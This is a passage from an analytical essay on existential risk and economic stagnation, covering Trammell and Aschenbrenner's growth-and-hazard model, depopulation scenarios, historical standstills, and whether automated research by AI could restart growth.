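To illustrate the danger of lost progress, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk of catastrophe may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnological hazards again. With enough replays, they write, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. If each replay carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, one would be more likely than not after 14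 replays.

In this example the world falls back and climbs again rather than standing still. A world that stayed at its 1924 level of technology would never build an atomic bomb. In the model, catastrophe is still certain eventually, but it could take an extremely long time because people would have so few ways to destroy themselves. The danger of stagnation therefore depends mostly on the hazard at the level of technology where progress stops.

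### How large the yearly hazard is

If the annual risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 per cent over a century and 10 per cent over a millennium. If the annual risk is one in a million, those chances fall to about 0.01 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Published estimates of the annual risk differ by more than this factor of 100.

Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes pose little risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), who used the record of natural catastrophes and the typical survival times of mammal species to put the natural hazard below one in 870,000 a year. The case against a standstill therefore rests almost entirely on dangers that people have created.

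Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the risk from engineered pandemics by three methods and got three very different ranges, as the philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives higher figures, about one in 30 over the next century for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration uses 0.1 per cent a year for all causes together, to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern (2007). The last column of the table shows what each estimate would imply if the risk stayed constant for a thousand years.

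| Danger | Estimate from | Chance per century | Chance per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | below 0.012% | below 0.12% |
| Engineered pandemics, lowest method | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.00016–0.008% | 0.0016–0.08% |
| Engineered pandemics, middle method | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.005–0.014% | 0.05–0.14% |
| Engineered pandemics, highest method | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.5–2% | 5–18% |
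| Engineered pandemics | Ord | 3.3% | 29% |
| Nuclear war | Ord | 0.1% | 1% |
| All causes | Stern | 9.5% | 63% |

Estimates of the hazard from engineered pandemics range from well below the natural hazard to hundreds of times above it. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so there is little evidence to narrow the range.

The figure for nuclear war is low because it covers only the chance that a war ends civilisation's prospects, and war itself is much more likely. A note in What We Owe The Future cites an estimate that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people, less than 1 per cent of humanity. Whether such a war could do lasting damage to the whole species depends largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Scientists have argued about its severity since the 1980s.

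Ord's total of one in six for all dangers this century does not apply to a stagnant world. Much of it comes from technologies that he expects people to develop during the century, including a one in ten risk from AI alone, and a standstill would prevent many of those dangers. His figure for engineered pandemics probably also allows for some improvement in biotechnology, so that row in the table may overstate the danger of a world that stopped today.

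### A few centuries or forever

The fuller version of the model adds policy. People can give up some of their potential consumption for safety, for instance by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of potential consumption that they keep, the hazard is

hazard = c × A^a × x^b

where a, b and c are constants. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they give up a growing share for safety. The hazard rises with technology at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

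In their illustration the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today. It rises for another 25 years, to a little under 0.18 per cent, and then declines slowly. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The table compares this growing world with one that stops at today's technology, using the same parameters for both.

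| Period from today | Chance of catastrophe if technology stops | Chance of catastrophe if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 14% |
| 300 years | 28% | 26% |
| 1,000 years | 66% | 34% |
| Forever | 100% | 35% |

With these numbers, the stagnant world is safer for roughly 270 years. That figure means little, because the economists chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see. More generally, if the hazard is still rising, a halt makes people safer at first but leaves them in more danger later, so the harm it does depends on how long it lasts.

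In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version of the paper, a reader asked why the graphs run for hundreds of years when people discussing AI risk usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. The benefits of growth in the model come mostly after the peak, which a shorter graph would leave out. In a January 2025 talk, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) acknowledged that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, whereas people usually assume that those who worry about the distant future should be the cautious ones.

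Uncertainty about the hazard also makes a long standstill more survivable than the average hazard would imply. If the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be less than 1 per cent. The true chance is about 45 per cent, because in half the cases the hazard is low and people probably survive. Each century without a catastrophe would also be evidence for the lower figure.

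MacAskill uses the same reasoning for the opposite case. In a note to What We Owe The Future, he supposes that someone gives a 90 per cent probability to a theory that civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in a century at our level of technology, and 10 per cent to a theory that the chance is 40 per cent. The overall chance of collapse is about 5 per cent. If civilisation did collapse and later recovered to the same level, the pessimistic theory would look much more likely, and the chance of a second collapse would be about 33 per cent.

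### Dangers that come from discovery

So far the danger has come from technologies that already exist. Discovery can also be dangerous in itself, as when a virology laboratory has an accident or engineers switch on an AI whose effects they cannot predict. Charles Jones modelled this in 2016 as a game of Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. If ten experiments each carry a 1 per cent chance, the total risk is 9.6 per cent whether people run them over ten years or a hundred. Stopping after three lowers it to 3 per cent. A standstill therefore lowers this risk, but a slowdown that only postpones experiments does not.

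Speed matters if the danger changes when experiments overlap. Suppose people run two experiments side by side instead of one after the other, finishing in half the time. If the yearly danger doubles, the total danger is unchanged. If it quadruples, perhaps because the same few safety inspectors have to cover both, the total doubles. If it rises by less than double, the total falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a society already spending on safety would respond to faster discovery by spending more, which makes it more likely that speed lowers the total. They point out that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes the same spending protects against every experiment under way. That assumption is realistic for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

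Real risk includes both state risk and transition risk. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, that rate is positive whenever there is any state risk.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Over infinite time, any constant hazard ends in catastrophe, so a path with some chance of lasting survival always offers better odds than a standstill. Even a state risk of one in a billion a year would produce this result, though nobody would notice the risk for millions of years. 2PM reads the paper as saying that a pause "merely increases exposure time", but this ignores any dangerous experiments that a pause would prevent.

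The initial benefit of halting research depends on how much of the present danger comes from research. If the hazard were 1 per cent a century, and four fifths of that came from existing weapons and an unstable climate, a halt would reduce it only to 0.8 per cent. If most of the hazard came from developing new pathogens or AI systems, a halt would remove most of it.

### Safety without new technology

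The hazard can also fall without new technology. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today because of treaties and political decisions, not new defences. Having fewer warheads does not reduce the risk in proportion, but it makes the worst outcomes less likely. The hazard could rise without new technology too, if treaties lapsed or more people gained the skill to make pathogens.

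In the illustration, where b is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the hazard by 19 per cent, and giving up half cuts it by 75 per cent. A stagnant world that gave up half its consumption would have a 24 per cent chance of catastrophe in a thousand years instead of 66 per cent. It still could not survive forever, because the hazard would have to keep falling towards zero, and with technology fixed, that would require consumption to fall towards zero too. This limit matters little to a society that expects its stagnation to last a few centuries.

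People might not choose to make the sacrifice. The model assumes a planner who discounts the future at 2 per cent a year. If growth stopped today, this planner would never give up consumption for safety, because incomes would never reach the level at which it seemed worthwhile. With a discount rate below about 0.75 per cent, the planner would start at once. Greater patience can therefore partly substitute for growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the related point that a permanent increase in wealth and a lower discount rate have similar effects on safety policy, so people who want a safer future can argue for either.

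### Whether progress leads to safety

The benefits of growth in the model depend on the hazard eventually falling towards zero. Many writers on existential risk believe that it will, and describe the present as a "time of perils" in which the danger is high but will soon drop to a permanently low level. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* quotes Aschenbrenner's hopeful view that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." A reader replied that this probably stops being true if the peak of the hazard is high enough. In the simple model, the height of the peak matters a great deal if people could stop before reaching it, but makes no difference if they are certain to reach it, since faster growth then only shortens their time there.

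Thorstad argues that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it well. Risk would also need to fall enormously to secure the very long future that longtermists hope for. Thorstad calculates that even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent per century.

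Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their simplest model gives no reason to expect safety. If technology has raised the hazard so far, they write, speeding it up would mean acting on "the blind hope" that the trend reverses. They try to supply a reason with the Kuznets curve. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad thinks this is the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and a society could not reduce them just by consuming less.

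The newer model partly meets this objection because its hazard rises with technology itself. But it also assumes that b is larger than a, so that safety measures can always outpace the dangers of new technology. Suppose technology doubles and people spend all the extra income on safety, so that x is one half. With the illustration's values, a = 1 and b = 2, the hazard halves. If a were 2, the hazard would stay the same, and if a were 3, it would double. The economists reply that if safety could never outpace danger, catastrophe would be unavoidable at any rate of growth unless consumption fell to zero, so the speed of growth would not affect long-run survival. It could still affect how long people survive. The model also has only one hazard, whereas the same safety spending protects much better against some dangers than others.

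The model's conclusion also depends on extra consumption losing value quickly as people get richer. Most macroeconomic estimates suggest that it does. If it lost value more slowly, rich societies would never spend enough on safety to survive indefinitely, and faster growth could shorten the time before a catastrophe. A world that stopped at a low level of technology could then last longer on average than one that kept growing.

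A further weakness is that real governments do not make the best possible choices. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending on smaller disasters, but they accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of growth. In one of their examples, safety improves at a pace that does not depend on technology. If the hazard is technology divided by the square of elapsed time, it falls fast enough to allow survival as long as technology grows less than in proportion to time. If technology grows fast enough, catastrophe becomes certain. Treaties and regulatory agencies may well improve at their own pace in this way, because they depend on trust and experience as well as money.

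The authors therefore say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth makes people safer in the model largely by leading them to regulate more strictly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from models of this type, arguing that if societies come to value safety over growth as they get richer, safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, all else being equal.

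With the illustration's values, the model also implies that a permanent slowdown would in the end be as fatal as stagnation. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, which means it rises more than 32-fold whenever the elapsed time doubles. In Jones's idea production function, a constant number of researchers with a β of 3 would eventually raise technology by only about 26 per cent over the same interval. Anyone who finds that implication implausible has a reason to doubt that the hazard depends so simply on technology and spending.

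## Whether stagnation could be permanent

The longtermist complaint about stagnation depends mainly on whether people could ever get out of it.

### Absorbing states and very long ones

In an absorbing state, the probability of leaving is zero in every later year. Extinction is the clearest example. A condition that people have a one in 10,000 chance of leaving each year is not absorbing, although it lasts 10,000 years on average. People living in it for a few generations could not tell it from an absorbing state, but the chance that it lasts a million years is about e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

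Stagnation can also become harder to escape over time. Suppose people have a one in two chance of escaping in the first thousand years, and the chance halves in each thousand years after that. Escape always remains possible, yet there is a 29 per cent chance that it never happens. Stagnation might work like this if some of the resources or skills needed for recovery were lost each century. Anyone who claims that stagnation is permanent has to identify a barrier that nobody can ever cross, or one that grows so quickly that every later attempt fails.

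Stagnation in the Empty Planet scenario could not be permanent, because the population keeps falling. A population of eight billion shrinking by 1 per cent a year would be down to one person in about 2,300 years. Well before then, either fertility would recover or humanity would die out.

### Bostrom's classification

In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could die out, stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a badly flawed form, or reach maturity in good shape and then ruin its prospects. By technological maturity he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets there. He lists three forms of it:

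- Unrecovered collapse: people lose much of their technology and never regain it.
- Plateauing: progress levels off far below maturity.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

Permanent stagnation differs from zero growth. It includes recurrent collapse, which has periods of rapid progress, and excludes a world that stands still for 10,000 years and then reaches technological maturity.

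Collapse seems the easiest of the three to recover from, as long as enough people survive. One worry is that the first industrial civilisation has burned the fuel that a second would need. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, coal reserves near the surface still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Survivors would probably also have written records of how industry works. MacAskill concedes in the notes that nobody knows when, or whether, the Americas would have industrialised without European contact, but those societies, unlike survivors of a collapse, would have had to invent everything for themselves.

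A 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay on plateauing equates a future without advanced AI with perpetual stagnation. It starts from Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and argues that settling other star systems, ending scarcity and guarding against every natural catastrophe are practically out of reach without advanced AI. If all of this is right, the essay's comparison of stagnation with extinction follows.

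The argument is weak where it moves from "very difficult" to "never". The essay suggests that some scientific projects could take millennia of cumulative effort without AI, which would be a long delay but not a permanent halt. Stagnation would be perpetual only if people also never built advanced AI. That would require every later generation in every country to refuse to build it, and the essay does not explain why they would.

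### Cultures that restart growth

MacAskill's case for recovery rests on cultural change. In a note to What We Owe The Future, he reasons that a stagnant world would lack the AI that could lock in one set of values, so cultures would keep changing over thousands of years and eventually one of them would restart growth.

A single culture that restarted growth could end global stagnation, since others could copy it or lose ground to it. The chance of recovery therefore depends heavily on the number of separate cultures. If 20 independent cultures each had a one in 10,000 chance of restarting growth in a given year, the world's chance would be about one in 500. If they had merged into a single world culture with the same odds, it would be one in 10,000. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that low fertility is now embedded in a culture shared by elites all over the world.

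He expects insular groups that stand outside that culture, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, to lead the recovery. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. Suppose, for example, that such groups make up 0.1 per cent of humanity and have four children per woman, while everyone else, including children who leave the groups, has 1.5. Replacement is 2.1, and a generation lasts 30 years.

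| Share of the groups' children who stay | World population starts to grow again | Population at its lowest (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | after about 180 years | 18 |
| 70% | after about 300 years | 7 |
| 50% | never | no lowest point |

The last row fails because women have four children each and half of those children leave, so only two per woman stay, which is below replacement. In general, the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay has to exceed 2.1 for many generations.

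Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, doubt that any group will manage this. Fertility has been falling in high-fertility groups too, and those that once averaged about six children per woman now often average about 2.5. In India, Geruso and Spears found fertility falling in all 16 groups they examined, divided by religion, education and region. Children also often abandon their parents' way of life. Vogl, whom they cite, finds that in populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences in fertility between families raise the average by only about 4 per cent. That would lift a rate of 1.66 to 1.73. If the gain were repeated in every generation and nothing else pushed fertility down, the rate would reach 2.1 after about six generations, but so far other factors have always pushed it down.

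Geruso and Spears also cite simulations by Warren in which a small group with consistently very high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. The 180 years in the table therefore look optimistic, but seven centuries is still finite. Geruso and Spears are mainly concerned with the next few hundred years, and they say there is "something silly" about extending the decline forever. Their evidence counts heavily against a quick recovery but much less against an eventual one.

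Population growth would not necessarily restart technological progress either. Hanson expects these groups to resist innovation, and thinks they would lose little by it in a world where nobody else was innovating. MacAskill points out that a larger population would not raise a country's income for hundreds of years, so people would need other reasons to have children. A world repopulated in this way might have few researchers until its culture changed again.

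### Whether fertility corrects itself

Like Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, Geruso and Spears know of no force that would bring fertility back to replacement, because each family chooses only its own number of children, not the average. Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with reliable records where some cohort of women born since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. No later cohort in any of those countries has averaged more than two.

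That record is discouraging, but it covers only a few decades. Even if the 27 countries were independent cases, which they are not, a 10 per cent chance of rebound in each generation would be compatible with no rebounds so far. Over ten generations, a country with that chance would have about a two in three chance of rebounding at least once. The record is therefore good evidence about the next fifty years but weak evidence about the next five hundred.

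Longer-range forecasts are less hopeful. Raftery and Ševčíková, whom Geruso and Spears cite, estimate a 90 per cent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. If world fertility converged on the American rate of 1.66 births per woman, annual births would fall from about 140 million to fewer than 10 million by 2445, a level last seen around 800 BCE. Restarting growth might also be harder with so few people. Geruso and Spears argue that complex products such as new vaccines depend on many narrow specialists, and that a much smaller population could not support as many.

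### Jones's policy trap

Governments might try to raise fertility, but Jones finds that they could act too late. In the second half of his article, he models how this trap develops when people decide how much time to spend raising children.

1. Parents care about their descendants and their own income, but they ignore the ideas their children will contribute to everyone else. Jones sets the numbers so that population falls by 0.5 per cent a year when parents decide alone.
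2. An ideal planner has the same preferences as the parents but also counts those ideas, and so wants more children.
3. The value of the extra ideas depends on how much knowledge there already is for each person. Jones measures this by A^β / N^λ, which in his units equals one divided by the growth rate of technology. It is 100 when technology grows by 1 per cent a year and 1,000 when it grows by 0.1 per cent. When the ratio is high, another generation of researchers adds very little to the existing stock.
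4. While parents decide alone, knowledge rises and population falls, so the ratio keeps climbing.
5. If the planner takes over before the ratio reaches about 1,020, the planner chooses enough children to bring it down. Extra people then become more valuable, and population and income grow forever.
6. If the planner takes over later, the planner still wants more children than parents would have, but too few to stop the ratio rising. Holding it at 1,020 would take population growth of 0.26 per cent a year. As the ratio rises, the planner wants fewer and fewer children, and in the end chooses the same decline as the parents.

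With Jones's values, and technology now growing by 1 per cent a year, the deadline is about 240 years away, when the ratio would reach 1,020. By then population would have fallen by 70 per cent and income per person would have doubled. The better outcome would also be demanding, because people would spend 46 per cent of their time raising children, compared with an eighth when parents decide alone. Jones counts education as part of raising children.

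In Jones's model, the planner could still bring about a recovery after the threshold by ordering more children, but no longer thinks them worth the effort. That judgement depends on how much the planner cares about the future, which Jones's planner discounts at 1.11 per cent a year. If the rate were below about 0.98 per cent and the other values stayed the same, the planner would always want a growing population, and it would never be too late. Jones mentions work by Farhi and Werning in which a planner gives later generations more weight than parents do. His result is therefore a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to leave the Empty Planet.

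### Three historical standstills

Societies have stagnated before. The best-known cases lasted for centuries, and the largest ended with help from outside.

Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, scholars in the Islamic world led in mathematics, optics and medicine, and invented methods for breaking codes. Historians disagree about when this progress slowed and by how much. The notes to What We Owe The Future conclude that a marked slowdown began between 1200 and 1400, and cite Chaney's finding that the share of books about science fell. According to Kuru, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed a billion. Change came in the nineteenth century, largely through imported European science and machinery. Europeans had earlier learned much of their mathematics and medicine from Arabic texts, so this knowledge stayed in use there even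 as progress stagnated where it had been produced.

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that its ironworks produced about 125,000 tons in 1078, though others think this too high. Invention later slowed, and the economic historians Broadberry, Guan and Li estimate that income per person was well below its eleventh-century level by 1850. Over the same period, the population grew from roughly 100 million to more than 400 million. The simplest version of the idea production function implies that four times as many people should have produced ideas faster. Yet growth did not restart in six centuries, which suggests that a larger population may not be enough to end stagnation. Sustained growth came only after China adopted foreign industrial technology.

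Tasmania was cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, when the sea rose. Until then, its people had used the same kinds of tools as other Australians. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted in the notes to What We Owe The Future, their bone tools gradually dwindled and then vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish had been second only to seals in the diet at one site, but they disappeared from it too. The islanders reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's men offered them fresh fish in 1777. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food was more worth the effort, so the change may not all be due to lost skill. Either way, a few thousand isolated people went many millennia without the kind of progress seen on larger landmasses. After British colonists arrived in 1803, violence and disease killed most of the population within a few decades.

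The small, isolated population of Flinders Island died out several thousand years after settling there, as Jones recounts from Kremer's work. The islanders had no boats that could make the crossing to nearby Tasmania.

A stagnant world would have no outside society to learn from. Its cultures could learn from one another, as Europe, China and the Islamic world did, but only if at least one of them was still advancing. Humanity as a whole may therefore be the better comparison. Between 10,000 BC and 1700, world population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year on average, and if technology kept pace with population, it improved about as slowly. By the standard of 0.1 per cent a year, the whole world was close to stagnation for nearly 12,000 years and escaped once. That suggests a chance of restarting of roughly one in 10,000 each year. A future stagnant world should have better chances, because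 it would have science, printing and mass literacy to build on.

### Restart or catastrophe

A standstill can end in two ways. Growth may restart, with probability r each year, or a catastrophe may end humanity's prospects, with probability h each year. If both rates are constant, the chance that the standstill is still going after t years is e^(−(h+r)t). Multiplying this by h and adding it up over all years gives the chance that the catastrophe comes first:

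a = h / (h + r)

With r at one in 500 and h at one in 10,000, a is 0.0001 / 0.0021, or about 5 per cent. The standstill lasts a little under 500 years on average. The table shows the results for other values of r and h.

| Chance of restart per year (r) | a if h is 1 in a million | a if h is 1 in 10,000 | a if h is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.05% | 5% | 33% |
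| 1 in 2,500 | 0.25% | 20% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the bottom row describes an absorbing state. In the other rows, a is close to h multiplied by the expected length of the standstill, as long as r is much larger than h, so the exact timing of recovery makes little difference. For example, a standstill that always lasted exactly 500 years would also carry a risk of about 5 per cent. The small effect of timing matters because recovery through high-fertility groups would be very unlikely at first and much more likely later.

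The evidence for r is thin. Large societies stayed stagnant for roughly 500 to 700 years, which fits the second row, but they had outside help. Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast implies that fertility has about a one in 2,600 chance of recovering each year, which is close to the third row, though that chance should rise as high-fertility groups grow. The figure of one in 10,000 from world history is probably too low. A value of a between 5 and 20 per cent therefore seems reasonable if h is one in 10,000, but h is even more uncertain than r.

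A small chance that stagnation is permanent adds directly to a. If there is a 5 per cent chance that r is zero, and r is otherwise one in 500, a rises from about 5 to nearly 10 per cent. Depopulation could also raise h. Geruso and Spears consider an asteroid that costs the same to deflect however many people are alive. At the same income per person, a 0.1 per cent tax on ten billion people would raise more than a 50 per cent tax on ten million.

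The formula also covers only one standstill, but growth that restarts may stop again. Suppose each recovery leads to another standstill with probability q. The chance that a catastrophe eventually strikes during a standstill is then a / (1 − (1 − a)q). If a is 5 per cent, the chance is about 9.5 per cent when q is one half and 34.5 per cent when q is 0.9. When q is 1, catastrophe is certain, and the cycle is a version of Bostrom's recurrent collapse.

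For a longtermist, *a* is roughly the share of humanity's future that entering a standstill would put at risk, not counting the time lost. If *a* is 5 per cent, stagnation would be about a twentieth as bad as extinction, which is a very large loss but far from the near-equality that the Forum essay suggests.

### The values of a recovered civilisation

Recovery might not restore the same future, because the people who restart growth may want different things. Hanson expects the groups that inherit a shrunken world to discard many values people now hold dear. MacAskill says a civilisation that recovered from collapse would have very different values from today's. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that present moral beliefs are better than average and that a "redraw" of civilisation would probably look worse.

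There is some evidence for MacAskill's view that today's society is morally better than average. The notes to What We Owe The Future cite an estimate that well over three quarters of people were in some form of bondage at the end of the eighteenth century, compared with about 0.5 per cent in forced labour or forced marriage today. But people judge other societies by their own standards, so almost any society would conclude that it was better than average. MacAskill also gives an example against his view, suggesting that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India, the world might have avoided large-scale factory farming, which he considers a moral atrocity. A recovering world's values would not be random, because it would inherit books, laws and institutions from the present one, although a recovery led by insular religious groups would favour particular values from the start.

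Even a modest change in values could matter more than the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a is 5 per cent and a recovered civilisation achieves 10 per cent less value than the present one would have. The standstill then lowers the expected value of the future by 14.5 per cent, and the change in values accounts for about two thirds of that loss. If the recovered civilisation instead achieved 10 per cent more value, the standstill would raise the expected value of the future by 4.5 per cent.

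## Whether advanced AI would end stagnation

Those who favor hastening advanced AI see it as the way out of a stagnation that could otherwise last for centuries. How well it would work depends on what caused the stagnation. AI could replace missing researchers fairly directly. It is much less clear how it would affect slow institutions, and it may not help with birth rates at all.

### Machines in the growth equation

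If machines can do research as well as people, the N in the idea production function becomes the number of people plus the number of such machines. The number of machines need not fall when the population does. Even a constant number would remove the population ceiling, though growth would still fade if ideas kept getting harder to find.

A growing number of machine researchers would do far better. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 per cent a year. If the number of machine researchers grew by 25 per cent a year, technology would eventually grow at λ/β times that rate, or about 8 per cent a year with λ at 1 and β at 3.

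However, somebody has to pay for the computers out of the economy's output. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machine researchers, and those researchers improve technology further. Growth speeds up only if each round of this loop is stronger than the last. Suppose that machines do all the research, that firms spend a constant share of output on them, and that capital earns a share s of national income. Doubling technology then multiplies output by 2^(1/(1−s)), because people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raise output again. Research effort rises by the same factor, so growth speeds up if

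λ / (1 − s) > β

The table applies this condition with λ at 1 and β at 3.

| Capital's share of income | Research effort after technology doubles | Effort needed to keep growth steady | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (about today's) | 2.8 times | 8 times | Growth slows |
| Two thirds | 8 times | 8 times | Growth is steady |
| Four fifths | 32 times | 8 times | Growth speeds up |

With these values, automating research is not enough. Machines would also have to take over much of the economy's other work. As s approaches 1, the condition holds for any β, which fits the result of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. If β were only one half, which the patent evidence would allow, automating research would be enough even at today's capital share.

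When the condition fails, population matters again. A shrinking workforce produces less, leaving less to spend on machine researchers, and the loop is too weak to make up the difference. With the values used earlier for the Empty Planet, technology would level off at 1.84 times its present level instead of 1.59.

### The tasks that remain

Charles Jones has since argued that the loop will be slow even if AI becomes very capable. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, where the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

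Suppose 90 per cent of tasks, measured by their share of costs, become almost free. Output in the model is

Y = (sum of share × (task output)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below 1, the exponent on task output is negative, so the terms for the nearly free tasks shrink to zero. The sum falls from 1 to 0.1, and output rises by a factor of 10^(σ/(1−σ)). This assumes nobody changes jobs. If people did all the tasks at first, and the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tenth and did those tasks equally well, those tasks would have ten times as much labour and output would be ten times higher again.

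| σ | Gain if displaced workers do not move | Gain if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 in their main calculations, and cite an estimate by Young (2025) of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. At 0.3, the gain with full redeployment is as large as 166 years of growth at 2 per cent. But this gain happens only once. Afterwards the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year.

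The same reasoning applies to research. If 90 per cent of research tasks became free and σ were 0.3, research effort would rise by a factor of 2.7 to 27. In the Empty Planet calculation with β = 3, income per person would then level off at 2.1 to 4.3 times today's level instead of 1.59 times. Growth would fall below 0.1 per cent after 135 to 145 years instead of 118. People would be much richer, but income would still level off because a shrinking population would be doing the remaining tenth of research tasks.

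But the automated share would presumably keep rising. Jones and Tonetti model this as a loop in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They measure the loop's strength by Φ, the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1 per cent. If Φ is 0.95, a 1 per cent rise leads to a further 0.95 per cent, then 0.90 per cent, and the effect dies away. If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before.

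They calculate Φ for two possible futures. In both, the share of tasks that need people dwindles towards zero but never reaches it.

| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
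| Long-run growth if population stops growing | fades to zero | still explodes |

The last row matters most for stagnation. Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1 per cent a year, and when Φ is below 1 their formula for long-run growth is Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Long-run growth is then 19 per cent a year, which the economy approaches very slowly, but it is zero if the population stops growing. If AI only continued the historical pattern, long-run growth would therefore still depend on the population growth that AI is supposed to replace, unless machines eventually did every task.

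Neither case is a forecast. The computer case starts with annual growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the current US rate. The private business case relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead of 3.6 points would almost disappear.

Others think the economists are too cautious. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can replace people in every task, growth no longer needs better technology, because people can build more computers and robots,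 assuming that energy and other hardware do not run short.

The size of the gains therefore depends heavily on robots. Advanced AI, as defined here, covers only cognitive work, while Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. They estimate that if cognitive labour worth a third of national income became infinitely productive, output would rise by just under a fifth, assuming σ is 0.3. If the displaced workers doubled the number of people doing physical work, the gain would be closer to a half. AI might design robots to do the remaining work, but the gains could not become very large until it did.

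Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's large benefits but may bring its risks forward, since damaging a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI could make everyone rich.

### AI's contribution to research in 2026

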